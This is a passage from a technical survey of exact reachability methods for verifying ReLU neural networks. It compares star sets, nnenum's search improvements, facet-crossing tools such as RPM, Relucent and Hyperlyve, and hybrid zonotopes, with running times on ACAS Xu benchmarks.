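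### Running times on one core and on many

In the same 2019 paper, Tran and colleagues compared star sets with plain polytopes on 17 ACAS Xu tasks, running both methods on 90 cores of a 96-core server with 384 GB of memory. They report that star sets were more than 70 times faster on average. That average includes tasks on which the polytope method reached its one-hour limit, so it depends partly on that limit. On the ten tasks that the polytope method finished, star sets were between 36 and 80 times faster.

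They also report that star sets were 19 times faster than Reluplex, but Reluplex cannot use several cores. For Property 3 on one network, star sets took 790 seconds on a single core and Reluplex took 653. Most of the speedup therefore came from parallel processing.

Exact reachability parallelizes well because the sets don't depend on each other. On the same network, the time fell from 790 seconds on one core to 80 seconds on ten, almost a tenfold speed-up. With 90 cores it fell only to 31 seconds, whereas a perfect speed-up would have brought it to about 9. A likely reason is that the computation goes layer by layer. Only one set enters the first layer, so only one core has work there, and in later layers the cores that finish early must wait for the slowest one. The 90-core run occupied about three and a half times as much processor time as the single-core run.

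Yang and colleagues found another drawback of the layer-by-layer order. At every layer, their Python program started parallel processes and copied the main program's memory to each of them. With many sets, this copying took up a large part of the running time. They instead compute the first few layers in the ordinary way, distribute the resulting sets once, and have each process carry its share through to the output. Bak and colleagues later let idle cores take sets from busy ones, and their speedup grew roughly in proportion to the number of cores, up to the 48 on their server.

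Yang and colleagues also compared face lattices with NNV's star sets on networks with two or three inputs. The table shows each program's running time divided by the number of pieces. Both programs used parallel processing, so a single core would take longer per piece.

| Network | Inputs | Layers | Neurons | Pieces | Face lattice, ms per piece | Star sets, ms per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
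| N2 | 2 | 1 | 500 | 16,760 | 1.5 | 38 |
| N3 | 2 | 1 | 500 | 4,339 | 1.8 | 12 |
| N4 | 2 | 1 | 1000 | 192,709 | 4.2 | not finished in 10 hours |
| N11 | 3 | 9 | 1427 | 25,312 | 18 | 72 |
| N12 | 3 | 14 | 2292 | 25,312 | 33 | 67 |
| N13 | 3 | 19 | 3057 | 462,833 | 43 | not finished in 10 hours |
| N14 | 3 | 24 | 3822 | 236,062 | 59 | not finished in 10 hours |

(For the three networks with one layer, Yang and colleagues first divided the input set into 1024 parts to give every core some work. Their piece counts therefore include some cuts that the network itself did not make.)

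With face lattices, the time per piece rises with the number of neurons, since every piece has to pass through all of them. N11 and N12 have the same number of pieces, but N12 has 61% more neurons and took almost twice as long. N14 has about half as many pieces as N13 but took 70% as long. Star sets don't show the same pattern, as N12 took slightly less time than N11. Face lattices were faster on all four networks that both methods finished, but the speedup fell from 25 times on N2 to two times on N12. The comparison covers only networks with very few inputs, where face lattices work best. According to the paper, the structure becomes complicated in high dimensions.

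The face lattice program took 511 seconds on eight processors to check Property 3 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs each. NNV's star sets took 7457 seconds. The gap reflects the software version as well as how the sets are represented. *NNV* reports 1371 seconds for the same task on four cores of the same processor model, using a version that solves fewer LPs.

On Property 1, which has a much larger input set, NNV's star sets failed to finish 31 of the 45 networks within five hours each. Face lattices finished all 45 in a total of 31,312 seconds, or nearly nine hours. Property 2 then took only 255 seconds because the program could reuse the pieces from Property 1.

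Large input sets remained difficult for exact star sets in later work. In 2023, Antal and colleagues implemented the method in HyPro, a C++ tool, and their implementation still timed out on three networks for Property 2.

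## Fewer neuron tests and depth-first search

An exact method has to visit every piece, but it can do so without solving hundreds of LPs for each one. The exact mode of nnenum, which Bak and colleagues published in 2020, cuts the input set in the same places as NNV's star-set method and ends with the same pieces. It is faster because it solves fewer LPs to find which neurons can split a set. It also visits the pieces in a different order, depth-first, so it uses less memory and finds violations sooner.

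Bak and colleagues added their improvements one at a time and timed each version on 180 instances (Properties 1–4 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks), with a ten-minute limit per instance on a laptop.

### Depth-first order

NNV works layer by layer, which is close to a breadth-first search of the tree of paths, while nnenum searches depth-first. After a cut, nnenum continues with one half and puts the other on a waiting list. When it reaches the end of a path, it resumes with the waiting set that is furthest through the network. Both orders visit the same tree, so they give the same answer.

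Depth-first search needs much less memory than breadth-first search because every waiting set is the unexplored half of a split on the current path, so there are never more waiting sets than splits on that path. For ACAS Xu, that means at most 300 waiting sets, which take about 5 MB if all are the maximum size. Breadth-first search holds a whole level of the tree at once. Every node has at least one child, so the levels never get smaller, and the last one contains every piece. For Property 9, that is 338,600 sets, or up to about 5 GB. In the worked example with seven pieces, depth-first search holds at most four sets (three waiting and one in progress), while breadth-first search ends up with all seven.

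This saving depends on checking each finished piece against the unsafe set and then discarding it. Anyone who wants the whole reachable set still has to store every piece.

Search order has little effect on running time when the network is safe, because the program has to visit every piece. When the network is unsafe, the program can stop at the first violation. Depth-first search finishes its first piece almost immediately, whereas breadth-first search finishes none until it has taken all the sets through nearly the whole network. Within ten minutes, breadth-first search solved 90 instances and depth-first search solved 124. All 34 additional instances were violations of Property 2.

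How soon a search finds a violation depends partly on luck. In Tran and colleagues' example, 60 of 421 pieces reached the unsafe set, so a search in random order would find one after about seven pieces on average. A real search order isn't random, and unsafe pieces may sit close together in a part of the tree that the program reaches late.

### One linear program instead of two

At every neuron, the program must determine whether the pre-activation $z_i$ can be positive, negative or both over the current star set. The first version of nnenum made two copies of the set, added $z_i \le 0$ to one and $z_i \ge 0$ to the other, and solved an LP for each to check whether it was empty. The second version instead used two LPs to find the minimum and maximum of $z_i$, as NNV does, which avoids the copying. The result is the same because the set has a point with $z_i \le 0$ exactly when the minimum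 is at most zero, and a point with $z_i \ge 0$ exactly when the maximum is at least zero. On Property 3 and network 1-1, the time fell from 526 to 232 seconds.

Bak (2020), in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, reports that copying sets took most of the running time at first, and that solving LPs then became the bottleneck. He next avoided computing both ends of each neuron's input range, since only their signs matter.

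To do this, nnenum stores one concrete point, a sample, with every set. The first sample is typically the centre of the input box, and the program applies the same affine maps and zeroing steps to it as to the set. If the sample's pre-activation at a neuron is positive, the maximum over the set must be positive too, so one LP for the minimum is enough. If the minimum is zero or more, the neuron is always on. If it is negative, the neuron splits the set, and the point that solves the LP becomes the sample for the negative half.

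Similarly, a negative sample needs only one LP, for the maximum. Only a sample with a pre-activation of exactly zero needs both LPs. On the same instance, the time halved again to 116 seconds.

### A zonotope around each star

Many neurons are so far from switching that a rough estimate of their range is enough. Nnenum gets this estimate from a zonotope that contains the star set. The zonotope has the same centre $c$ and basis $G$ as the star, but lets $\alpha$ range over a box, $l_j \le \alpha_j \le u_j$. The smallest and largest values of $z_i$ over the zonotope are

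$$c_i + \sum_j \min(l_j G_{ij},\, u_j G_{ij}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_i + \sum_j \max(l_j G_{ij},\, u_j G_{ij}).$$

For ACAS Xu each sum has five terms. If both values have the same sign, the neuron is stable and the program solves no LP. Otherwise it falls back on the sample point and an LP. (The corresponding formulas in the paper mix up the generators and the direction of optimisation, so an implementation should use the version above.)

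The input set of an ACAS Xu property is a box, so the star and the zonotope start out identical. Affine maps and zeroing steps change only $c$ and $G$, which the two sets share. A cut adds an inequality to the star but, in the simplest version, leaves the zonotope unchanged. The zonotope therefore still contains the star, and any neuron that is stable over the zonotope is also stable over the star. This means the zonotope estimate never rules out a real split, though it may fail to rule out some impossible ones.

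### Testing a whole layer before cutting

The original procedure tests the neurons in a layer one at a time. By the time it reaches a neuron, earlier ones may have split the set into many parts, and it has to repeat the test on each part. If five earlier neurons each split every part, the procedure tests the next neuron 32 times.

Nnenum instead tests all the neurons of a layer right after the affine map. Each part of a set is a subset of the original, so a neuron that is stable over the original is stable over every part, and one test replaces 32. However, an unstable neuron gets tested more often, because the program tests it again after each cut in case it has become stable. The change moderately increased the number of solved instances, from 147 to 152.

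### Shrinking the box after a cut

The zonotope becomes less useful as the search goes deeper, because each cut shrinks the star but not the zonotope's box. Late in a long path, almost every estimated range contains zero, so the program has to solve LPs again. Bak and colleagues therefore tried two ways of shrinking the box after each cut.

The more accurate one finds the smallest and largest values that the star's inequalities allow for each $\alpha_j$. This gives the smallest possible box but takes two LPs per unknown, which is ten per cut for ACAS Xu and would be 1568 per cut with 784 pixels.

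The simpler method uses only the current box and the new inequality, $f \cdot \alpha \le g$, and no LP:

1. Find the corner $v$ of the box where $f \cdot \alpha$ is smallest, by taking $l_j$ where $f_j \ge 0$ and $u_j$ where $f_j < 0$.
2. Compute the slack $s = g - f \cdot v$. If it is negative, the whole box violates the inequality and the set is empty.
3. Where $f_j > 0$, lower the upper limit of $\alpha_j$ to $l_j + s/f_j$ if that is less than $u_j$. Where $f_j < 0$, raise the lower limit to $u_j - s/|f_j|$ if that is more than $l_j$.

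For example, take the square $[-1,1]^2$ and the cut $2\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le -1$. The left side is smallest at the corner $(-1,-1)$, where it equals $-3$, so the slack is 2. The upper limit of $\alpha_1$ falls from 1 to 0 and the upper limit of $\alpha_2$ stays at 1, so the box shrinks to half its area.

The simpler method misses bounds that follow only from several cuts together. In the example with seven pieces, the cuts $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \ge 0$ and $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \ge 0$ together leave the right-hand triangle of the square. Each cut alone leaves a triangle that touches all four sides of the square, so the simpler method doesn't shrink the box. The LP method combines the two cuts and derives $\alpha_1 \ge 0$. Both methods can use the third cut, $\alpha_1 \ge 1/2$, to raise the lower limit of $\alpha_1$ to 1/2.

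If a fourth neuron has pre-activation $2\alpha_1 - 1/2$ on that piece, its estimated range over the original square is −2.5 to 1.5, so it would need an LP. Over the smaller box the range is 0.5 to 1.5, so the neuron is always on. The result stays exact because both methods remove only parts of the box that contain no point of the star.

### What each improvement contributed

Each row of the table adds one improvement to the row above it. All versions except the last use a single thread. The last two columns give the time in seconds for network 1-1, which satisfies both properties.

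| Version | Solved, of 180 | Property 3 | Property 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 90 | 561 | over 600 |
| Depth-first | 124 | 526 | over 600 |
| Ranges instead of copies | 131 | 232 | 404 |
| Sample point | 147 | 116 | 159 |
| Zonotope | 147 | 80 | 165 |
| Whole layer tested first | 152 | 58 | 128 |
| Box shrunk by the simple method | 166 | 58 | 46 |
| 12 threads | 180 | 12 | 10 |

On Property 3, which has a small input set, the plain zonotope saves a third of the time and shrinking its box saves nothing. The input set of Property 2 is thousands of times larger. The plain zonotope doesn't help there, probably because paths have many more cuts, but shrinking the box reduces the time by almost two thirds.

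Overall, shrinking the box with LPs solved 157 instances instead of 166. On Property 3 it took 103 seconds, longer than not shrinking the box at all. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which should suit the LP method fairly well, so the simple method probably has a larger advantage on networks with more inputs.

With 12 threads on a laptop with six physical cores, nnenum solved every instance, the slowest in 408 seconds. The speedup was usually about fivefold on safe networks but varied widely on unsafe ones. For Property 2, the time on network 2-9 fell from 94 seconds to 2, far more than splitting the same work among 12 threads could achieve, because one thread happened to start near a violation. On network 1-3, the time fell only from 26 seconds to 21.

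### How much better a filter could be

Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024), in *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, counted LPs instead of seconds. They also tried two replacements for the zonotope's box. An octatope lets $\alpha$ range over a polytope whose inequalities have the form $\pm\alpha_i \pm \alpha_j \le b$, with at most two unknowns each. A hexatope allows only differences, $\alpha_i - \alpha_j \le b$. Both can fit a star more closely than a zonotope can. These are the counts for Property 3 on network 1-6:

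| Filter | LPs to find neuron ranges | LPs to shrink the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91,762 | 0 |
| Zonotope, box never shrunk | 11,152 | 0 |
| Zonotope, box shrunk | 3,382 | 12,765 |
| Hexatope | 2,635 | 38,400 |
| Octatope | 2,571 | 115,200 |
| Perfect filter | 1,886 | not applicable |

A perfect filter would still leave 1,886 LPs, for neurons that really are unstable. The zonotope with a shrunken box already removes 98% of the LPs that any filter could remove, so a more elaborate shape could remove few more here. Such a shape also takes far more computation to maintain, and the octatope needs more LPs in total than the method with no filter.

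The counts also help explain why shrinking with LPs did badly on Property 3. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues measured seven instances from Properties 3 and 4, and in all of them shrinking the zonotope's box took more LPs than it saved. For network 1-6, shrinking took 12,765 LPs and saved 7,770.

The argument for octatopes is that they should be faster to optimise over, because the problem reduces to minimum-cost flow, which has algorithms with better guarantees than those for general LPs. In practice, the available flow solver took about 1.9 milliseconds per call and failed on 0.65% of calls, while the commercial LP solver Gurobi took 0.17 milliseconds on the same problems and always succeeded. So far, octatopes have therefore not made exact enumeration faster.

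### The number of paths stays the same

On Property 9, nnenum with all these improvements and 12 threads is 143 times faster than NNV, but it still goes through the same 338,600 paths. A tree with that many leaves has 338,599 splits. Even with a perfect filter, nnenum would solve an LP at each split to find a point on the other side, and then check each finished piece against the unsafe set. Better tests can only reduce the work per piece towards that minimum.

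On property 7, nnenum took 5948 seconds to search the hundreds of millions of paths that came before the first violation. On property 8, which is also violated, the search took 0.7 seconds, most of which was Python's startup time.

Enumeration also does unnecessary work when a property is easy to prove. Property 1 limits an output to 1500, but on network 1-1 that output is always below 1. Neurify, a tool that bounds the outputs with intervals and splits only if the bounds are too loose, proved the property in 0.1 seconds. Nnenum took 10 seconds because it visited every piece. On Property 9, nnenum was faster, taking 88 seconds while Neurify took 393. Exact enumeration can therefore be faster than approximation when the margin of safety is narrow, provided that there are few enough pieces to visit.

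Bak and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tuned their program to ACAS Xu. They also consider enumeration the wrong approach for larger image networks.

### Later star-set tools

Other star-set programs have also adopted the zonotope filter. Link (2025) notes in *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* that it speeds up approximate star methods as well as exact ones, since both need the neurons' ranges. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), NNV now tries sample inputs first, then a rough approximation, then a tighter one with the zonotope filter, and finally exact analysis where possible.

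Bak's *nnenum* describes a later version of the tool that mixes exact and approximate steps. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* reports that the tool also uses, alongside zonotopes, a fast estimate that keeps one lower and one upper linear bound. *Clip-and-Verify* also shrinks domains with linear constraints, using the idea to speed up verification more generally.

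In the 2026 competition, nnenum came 11th of 13 tools. This ranking is weak evidence about exact enumeration, because the score sums results across benchmarks and nnenum entered only half of the 24 in the main track. It also ran on CPUs, while most of its competitors used GPUs. NNV came fifth, and n2v, a Python successor from the same developers, came eighth. n2v still offers exact star sets and solves its LPs in batches.

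Bak's group had more success with a new tool, vibecheck, which came second. They built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues report that it still uses star sets and zonotopes but combines them with other bounding methods and a branch-and-bound search on graphics processors.

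## Removing redundant constraints and moving from region to region

A region of an ACAS Xu network can have up to 310 inequalities, although about ten are enough to describe an average one. Deleting the redundant inequalities makes every later LP on that region smaller. It also leaves only those that define the region's facets, and each facet borders either a neighbouring region or the outside of the input set. A program can therefore enumerate regions by moving from one to the next across facets instead of searching the tree of paths, but it still has to visit every region.

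### Testing an inequality with one linear program

An inequality is redundant if the others already imply it. To test $a_i \cdot x \le b_i$, take it off the list and solve

$$\max_x \; a_i \cdot x \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_j \cdot x \le b_j \;\; \text{for all } j \ne i .$$

If the maximum is at most $b_i$, every point that satisfies the other inequalities also satisfies this one, so it stays off the list. If the maximum is larger or does not exist, the inequality is essential and goes back on the list.

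One region in the worked example with seven pieces was a trapezoid with corners $(1/2, \pm 1/2)$ and $(1, \pm 1)$, described by seven inequalities. The inequality $x_2 \le 1$ is redundant because the other six already limit $x_2$ to at most 1. Removing $x_1 \ge 1/2$ lowers the minimum of $x_1$ from 1/2 to 0, so that inequality defines a facet. So does $x_1 \le 1$, because without it $x_1$ has no upper bound.

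Gaines and Bi avoid unbounded LPs by loosening the inequality instead of deleting it. They replace $b_i$ with $b_i + 1$ and check whether the solution violates the original limit. For $x_1 \le 1$, the loosened maximum is 2, which gives the same answer.

When two inequalities are identical, each makes the other redundant, so testing each against the full list would remove both and lose the facet they define. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, therefore remove duplicates before testing for redundancy.

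The test takes one LP per inequality. Yarbrough and colleagues found 39,835 regions in an ACAS Xu network, so 310 tests per region would require about 12 million LPs.

### Skipping most of the tests with a bounding box

Most redundant inequalities have boundaries far from the region, so a bounding box is enough to show that they are redundant. The program finds the smallest and largest value of each input over the region, which takes $2d$ LPs for $d$ inputs, or ten for ACAS Xu. For each inequality $a_i \cdot x \le b_i$, it then computes the largest value of $a_i \cdot x$ over the box, with the same kind of sum that nnenum uses for zonotopes. If this value is strictly less than $b_i$, the inequality's boundary does not touch the region, and the program deletes the inequality without solving an LP for it.

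The comparison has to be strict. The trapezoid's bounding box is $1/2 \le x_1 \le 1$, $-1 \le x_2 \le 1$. The largest value of $x_1$ over this box is 1, so a test that allowed equality would delete the facet $x_1 \le 1$. The strict test removes $x_1 \ge -1$ and leaves the other six inequalities to be checked with LPs.

In Vincent and Schwager's experiments, the box eliminated up to 90% of the redundant inequalities. At that rate, a region with 310 inequalities and ten facets would need about 50 LPs (ten for the box and 40 for the remaining inequalities) instead of 310. They also tried ray shooting, but it saved no time. This method follows a line outwards from a point inside the region and marks the first boundary it hits as a facet.

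### Finding all the facets at once

Hyperlyve, the tool by Yarbrough and colleagues, replaces the separate tests with one geometric computation. This requires a point inside the region, so the program first solves an LP for the Chebyshev centre, the centre $c$ of the largest ball that fits inside:

$$\max_{c,\,r} \; r \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_i \cdot c + r\,\|a_i\| \le b_i \;\; \text{for all } i.$$

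If the radius $r$ is zero or negligible, the region has no interior and the program discards it. Otherwise the program moves the origin to $c$, which makes every $b_i$ positive, and divides each inequality by its $b_i$. Each inequality becomes $v_i \cdot x \le 1$ with $v_i = a_i / b_i$, and the program treats each $v_i$ as a point.

The convex hull of these points is the smallest convex set that contains them all. Its corners correspond to the region's facets, and every $v_i$ that is not a corner belongs to a redundant inequality. The hull's facets correspond to the region's corners, so the program gets those corners as well.

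For the trapezoid, $(3/4, 0)$ is a suitable centre. The seven inequalities become the points $(4,0)$, $(-4,0)$, $(-4/3, 4/3)$, $(-4/3, -4/3)$, $(-4/7, 0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The first four are the corners of the hull, so their inequalities define the trapezoid's four facets. The point $(-4/7, 0)$ is inside the hull, and $(0, \pm 1)$ lie on its edges because $x_2 \le 1$ and $x_2 \ge -1$ each touch the trapezoid only at a corner.

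Hyperlyve computes the hull with the standard routine QHull. With $m$ inequalities and $d$ inputs, the worst-case amount of computation grows like $m^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$, where $\lfloor d/2 \rfloor$ is $d/2$ rounded down. For 60 inequalities, that is 3600 with five inputs, about 13 million with eight and about 780 million with ten. Yarbrough and colleagues expect LPs combined with a bounding box to become the better choice as the number of inputs grows.

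### Why regions have at most 2d facets on average

Gaines and Bi proved that regions have at most $2d$ facets on average. Their theorem extends a 1991 result about flat hyperplanes to the bent boundaries of networks of any width and depth.

The proof counts the $R$ regions and the $W$ walls, where a wall is a flat piece of boundary between two regions. Each wall is a facet of exactly two regions, so the average number of facets per region is $2W/R$. To show that this average is at most $2d$, it is enough to show that $W \le dR$.

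We add the neurons one at a time, layer by layer. Each new neuron's boundary consists of some number $w$ of flat patches, which meet along $s$ seams where the boundary crosses older walls. Each patch cuts one region in two, so the number of regions $R$ grows by $w$. The patches are new walls, and each seam cuts an old wall in two, so the number of walls $W$ grows by $w + s$.

The new boundary is itself a space of $d-1$ dimensions, with the patches as its regions and the seams as its walls. If the theorem already holds in $d-1$ dimensions, then $s \le (d-1)w$. So $W$ grows by at most $dw$ while $R$ grows by $w$. The count starts with one region and no walls, so $W$ never exceeds $dR$. (With one input, the boundary is a set of separate points and there are no seams.)

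For example, three lines in the plane make seven regions and nine walls. The closed ring in Gaines and Bi's example adds six regions and six walls and cuts six existing walls in two, for a total of 13 regions and 21 walls. The average number of facets per region rises from 2.6 to 3.2, still below the limit of 4.

Gaines and Bi also enumerated the regions of small trained networks. Networks with five inputs and one layer of 16 neurons had about 6900 regions, with 9.0 facets on average. Networks with four such layers had about 5 million regions, over 700 times as many, but the average number of facets rose only to 9.8.

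Individual regions can differ greatly from the average. In three networks trained on real data, the regions that contained training examples tended to have more than $2d$ facets. The theorem applies to the whole input space, and restricting the inputs to a box can push the average slightly above $2d$. For example, cutting a cube through its center, at right angles to a long diagonal, leaves two regions with seven facets each, although $2d$ is 6.

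For ACAS Xu, the theorem means that a region reduced to its facets takes about 480 bytes instead of up to 15 kB, so the 338,600 pieces of Property 9 would fit in about 160 MB instead of up to 5 GB. The program still has to examine all 310 inequalities to find the ten that define facets, and the theorem does not limit the number of regions.

Vertices describe a region less compactly. Gaines and Bi prove a matching bound for faces of every dimension, which implies that regions have at most $2^d$ vertices on average, the number in a $d$-dimensional cube. Any method that lists vertices, including the convex-hull routine, therefore needs a network with few inputs.

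### Crossing from one region to the next

Once a program can find facets, it can enumerate regions as follows:

1. Evaluate the network at a point in the interior of some region and record the activation pattern.
2. Write down the inequality for each neuron, add those of the input set, and delete the redundant ones.
3. For each remaining facet that comes from a neuron, flip the neurons whose boundary lies on that facet. The result is the neighbour's activation pattern.
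4. If the pattern is new, add it to the list of known patterns and to the queue.
5. Take the next pattern from the queue and return to step 2. Stop when the queue is empty.

Moving from region to region across facets finds every region in a convex input set, because a straight line between any two regions, shifted slightly if necessary to miss the places where facets meet, crosses only facets.

Crossing a facet usually flips only the one neuron whose boundary lies on it, but sometimes several neurons flip at once. In the six-neuron network of Stargalla and colleagues, neurons $b$, $p$ and $q$ are on and $a$, $c$ and $r$ are off in the region $x \le 0$, $y \ge 0$. On the other side of $y = 0$, only $c$ and $r$ are on, so five of the six neurons flip. Flipping $b$ alone would give a pattern that no input produces.

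Vincent and Schwager prove a rule that covers such cases. A neuron can change state only if its boundary coincides with the facet or its pre-activation is zero throughout the current region. The program processes these neurons layer by layer, recomputes each one's inequality from the new states of the earlier neurons, and chooses the state that puts the neighbour on the correct side.

Unlike a search of the tree of paths, this walk can reach the same region from several directions, so the program has to store the patterns it has already visited. Each pattern takes one bit per neuron, which comes to about 13 MB for the 338,600 pieces of Property 9. The program can move finished regions to disk.

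### Three programs that cross facets

Vincent and Schwager's program, Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), follows these steps using LPs and a bounding box. They tested it on Property 3 with four ACAS Xu networks, using a single core. On the two unsafe networks, RPM found a violation in 0.01 seconds, probably in or near the first region it examined, while face lattices took 5 to 7 seconds. On the two safe networks, RPM took 20 and 32 seconds, while face lattices took 9 and 17. For a larger network, which models an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway, RPM took 44 hours to find 93,298 regions, or 1.7 seconds per region.

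RPM can sometimes skip most of a network's regions. Vincent and Schwager trained a network to predict the next state of an oscillator and joined ten copies end to end to predict ten steps ahead, which gave a network with 33,946 regions. They wanted all the starting states that lead into a small target set. Because the network was invertible with a continuous inverse, these states formed one connected set, and the search only had to continue from regions that contained some of them. It visited 2,735 regions and took one minute instead of 16. Few exact methods reduce the number of regions visited in this way, but the reduction depends on the network having this special property.

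**Relucent**, a Python package by Gaines and Bi, searches breadth-first, solves an LP for every neuron in every region, and records which regions are neighbours. According to its PyPI page, it avoids computing vertices, which speeds up local searches in higher dimensions. The largest networks in the paper took up to 12 hours on 32 processors. Even in the networks with about 5 million regions, any region could be reached from any other by crossing at most about 71 facets.

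**Hyperlyve.** Yarbrough and colleagues combine facet crossing with the tree structure of the layers. Their program first finds the regions that the first layer makes in the input set. The second layer's boundaries are flat within each of these parent regions, so the program crosses facets there without leaving the parent. It then does the same inside each new region for the third layer. For an ACAS Xu network, it therefore handles about 60 inequalities at a time (50 from the layer and about ten from the parent) instead of 310.

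Different parents never share a region, so each processor core can work on its own parent without consulting a common list of visited patterns. (In the paper's pseudocode, the inequalities for a new region come only from the facets of the previous one. Taken literally, this would miss boundaries that only the new region touches, so an implementation should start from all the inequalities of the layer and the parent.)

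### Stopping before the end

All three programs start producing finished regions early and can stop at the first violation. In RPM and Relucent, the finished regions form a connected patch around the starting point. Gaines and Bi used such patches for two networks too large to enumerate, stopping after 8 million regions. Hyperlyve's finished regions may be scattered because they come from several parents at once. In one test on a control problem with four inputs, Hyperlyve found the only violation after 13 seconds, while the full check took 125 seconds.

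Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, design their search to stop early. To explain why a network chose one action and not another, they start in the region containing the given input and cross facets until they reach a region where the network chooses the other action.

Vincent and Schwager present early stopping as an advantage over all earlier exact methods, which went through the network layer by layer. Nnenum's depth-first search can also stop early, so early stopping does not require facet crossing.

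### When many boundaries meet at one point

Some networks are not in general position by design, so more than $d$ boundaries meet at one point. Yarbrough and colleagues train networks as stability certificates for control systems. A certificate must be zero at the system's resting point and positive everywhere else, so they set the first layer's biases to zero, which makes all of that layer's boundaries pass through the origin. They report that RPM returns wrong results on such networks.

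Rounding can cause an error in the trapezoid, where the boundaries $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 = x_2$ meet at the corner $(1,1)$. The inequality $x_2 \le 1$ is redundant, but the LP's maximum exactly equals the limit of 1. If rounding raises that maximum to 1.0000001, the program treats the inequality as a facet and crosses into a region that does not exist. Rounding the maximum down does no harm here, but a similar error near a very short facet could make the program miss a real neighbour.

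Hyperlyve uses the Chebyshev centre, the centre of the largest ball that fits inside a region, to rule out false neighbours, since a region that does not exist contains no ball. It also flips all neurons whose boundaries coincide on a facet. The test on the ball's radius has a tolerance, so the program could discard a real region that is extremely thin.

### Cutting edges instead of regions

In *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, Berzins (2023) works on edges instead of regions. With $d$ inputs, an edge lies on $d-1$ boundaries and borders $2^{d-1}$ regions, one for each choice of sides. When a new neuron cuts that edge, a program that handles regions separately computes the same new corner $2^{d-1}$ times, or 16 times for five inputs.

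Berzins's program stores each vertex and edge once, whereas Yang and colleagues store a separate face lattice for every piece. It finds and splits the edges that a neuron cuts as Yang and colleagues do, then joins new vertices that lie on the same two-dimensional face. These simple operations on large arrays suit a graphics processor (GPU), and the program handles millions of vertices, edges and other faces in seconds on a consumer machine.

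The number of vertices still makes the method impractical above eight inputs. The method outputs vertices and edges, so a user who needs the inequalities of each region has to reconstruct them. It also assumes that at most $d$ boundaries meet at a point. If it stops early, it may not have finished a single region, because it has processed only some of the neurons over the whole input set.

### Hyperlyve's running times

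Yarbrough and colleagues timed the three facet-crossing programs on a server with a 64-core processor and a one-hour limit:

| Network | Inputs | Regions | RPM, s | Relucent, s | Hyperlyve, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 236 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 280,217 | over 3600 | over 3600 | 77.6 |
| Lorenz stability certificate | 3 | 8222 | wrong result | 19.8 | 4.8 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
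| ACAS Xu | 5 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1212.3 | 8.0 |
| SIS6 stability certificate | 6 | 284 | wrong result | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 6,370,164 | over 3600 | over 3600 | 940.2 |

The paper's headline claim is that Hyperlyve is over 150 times faster than competing tools, based on the comparison with Relucent on ACAS Xu. On the same network, Hyperlyve was 44 times faster than RPM. On Stanford Bunny, it was 14 times faster than Relucent and 19 times faster than RPM.

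On the three networks with fewer than 1000 regions, an older tool was faster than Hyperlyve. Hyperlyve took 4.6 seconds on each, which suggests a fixed overhead of about 4.6 seconds. Its advantage is clearest on the largest networks, TaxiNet and Rejoin, which neither competing tool finished.

Some of the speedup probably comes from the 64 cores. Vincent and Schwager ran RPM on a single core, and if Yarbrough and colleagues also ran it on one core, parallel processing alone could account for a 44-fold speedup. Yarbrough and colleagues do not separate this effect from the time saved by the convex-hull routine.

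The comparison also leaves out nnenum, which does not compute facets. Without the apparent overhead, Hyperlyve took about 0.09 milliseconds per region on ACAS Xu, while nnenum took 0.26 milliseconds per piece for Property 9 on a six-core laptop. The input sets and machines differ, but these figures give no reason to compute facets for an ordinary safety check. Facets are worth computing when a user needs to know which regions are neighbours or to analyse each region further, as in Hyperlyve's stability tests.

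## Storing all pieces in one formula

Every exact method described so far writes down each piece separately. A hybrid zonotope instead stores the whole reachable set of a ReLU network in one formula, whose length grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The set still has just as many pieces. Building the formula is quick, but checking whether the set is empty can take exponential time.

### A zonotope with two-valued variables

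Bird, Pangborn and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid zonotopes*, introduced this kind of set for systems that combine continuous motion with on/off decisions. It has the form

$$Z = \{\, c + G\xi + H\beta \;:\; A\xi + B\beta = b,\;\; \xi \in [-1,1]^p,\;\; \beta \in \{-1,1\}^q \,\}.$$

The $p$ entries of $\xi$ vary continuously, as in an ordinary zonotope. Each of the $q$ entries of $\beta$ is either −1 or 1.

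Once we fix $\beta$, the terms $H\beta$ and $B\beta$ are constants, leaving a zonotope with centre $c + H\beta$ and the equality constraints $A\xi = b - B\beta$. This is a polytope, and every polytope can be written this way. As a star set, its predicate is a box plus some equations. There are $2^q$ ways to choose $\beta$, so $Z$ is a union of up to $2^q$ polytopes. Some choices lead to contradictory equations and contribute nothing. Bird and colleagues prove the converse, that any union of finitely many polytopes is a hybrid zonotope.

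### One ReLU as a small set

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation $v$ lies between $-a$ and $a$, and let $x = \max(0, v)$. The possible pairs $(v, x)$ form two line segments, one from $(-a, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and the other from there to $(a, a)$. Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, write them as a hybrid zonotope. With the sign of $\beta$ reversed, so that 1 means on, their formula is

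$$v = \tfrac{a}{2}(1 - \xi_1 - \xi_2 + \beta), \qquad x = \tfrac{a}{2}(1 - \xi_2),$$

$$\xi_1 + \xi_3 = 1 + \beta, \qquad \xi_2 + \xi_4 = 1 - \beta.$$

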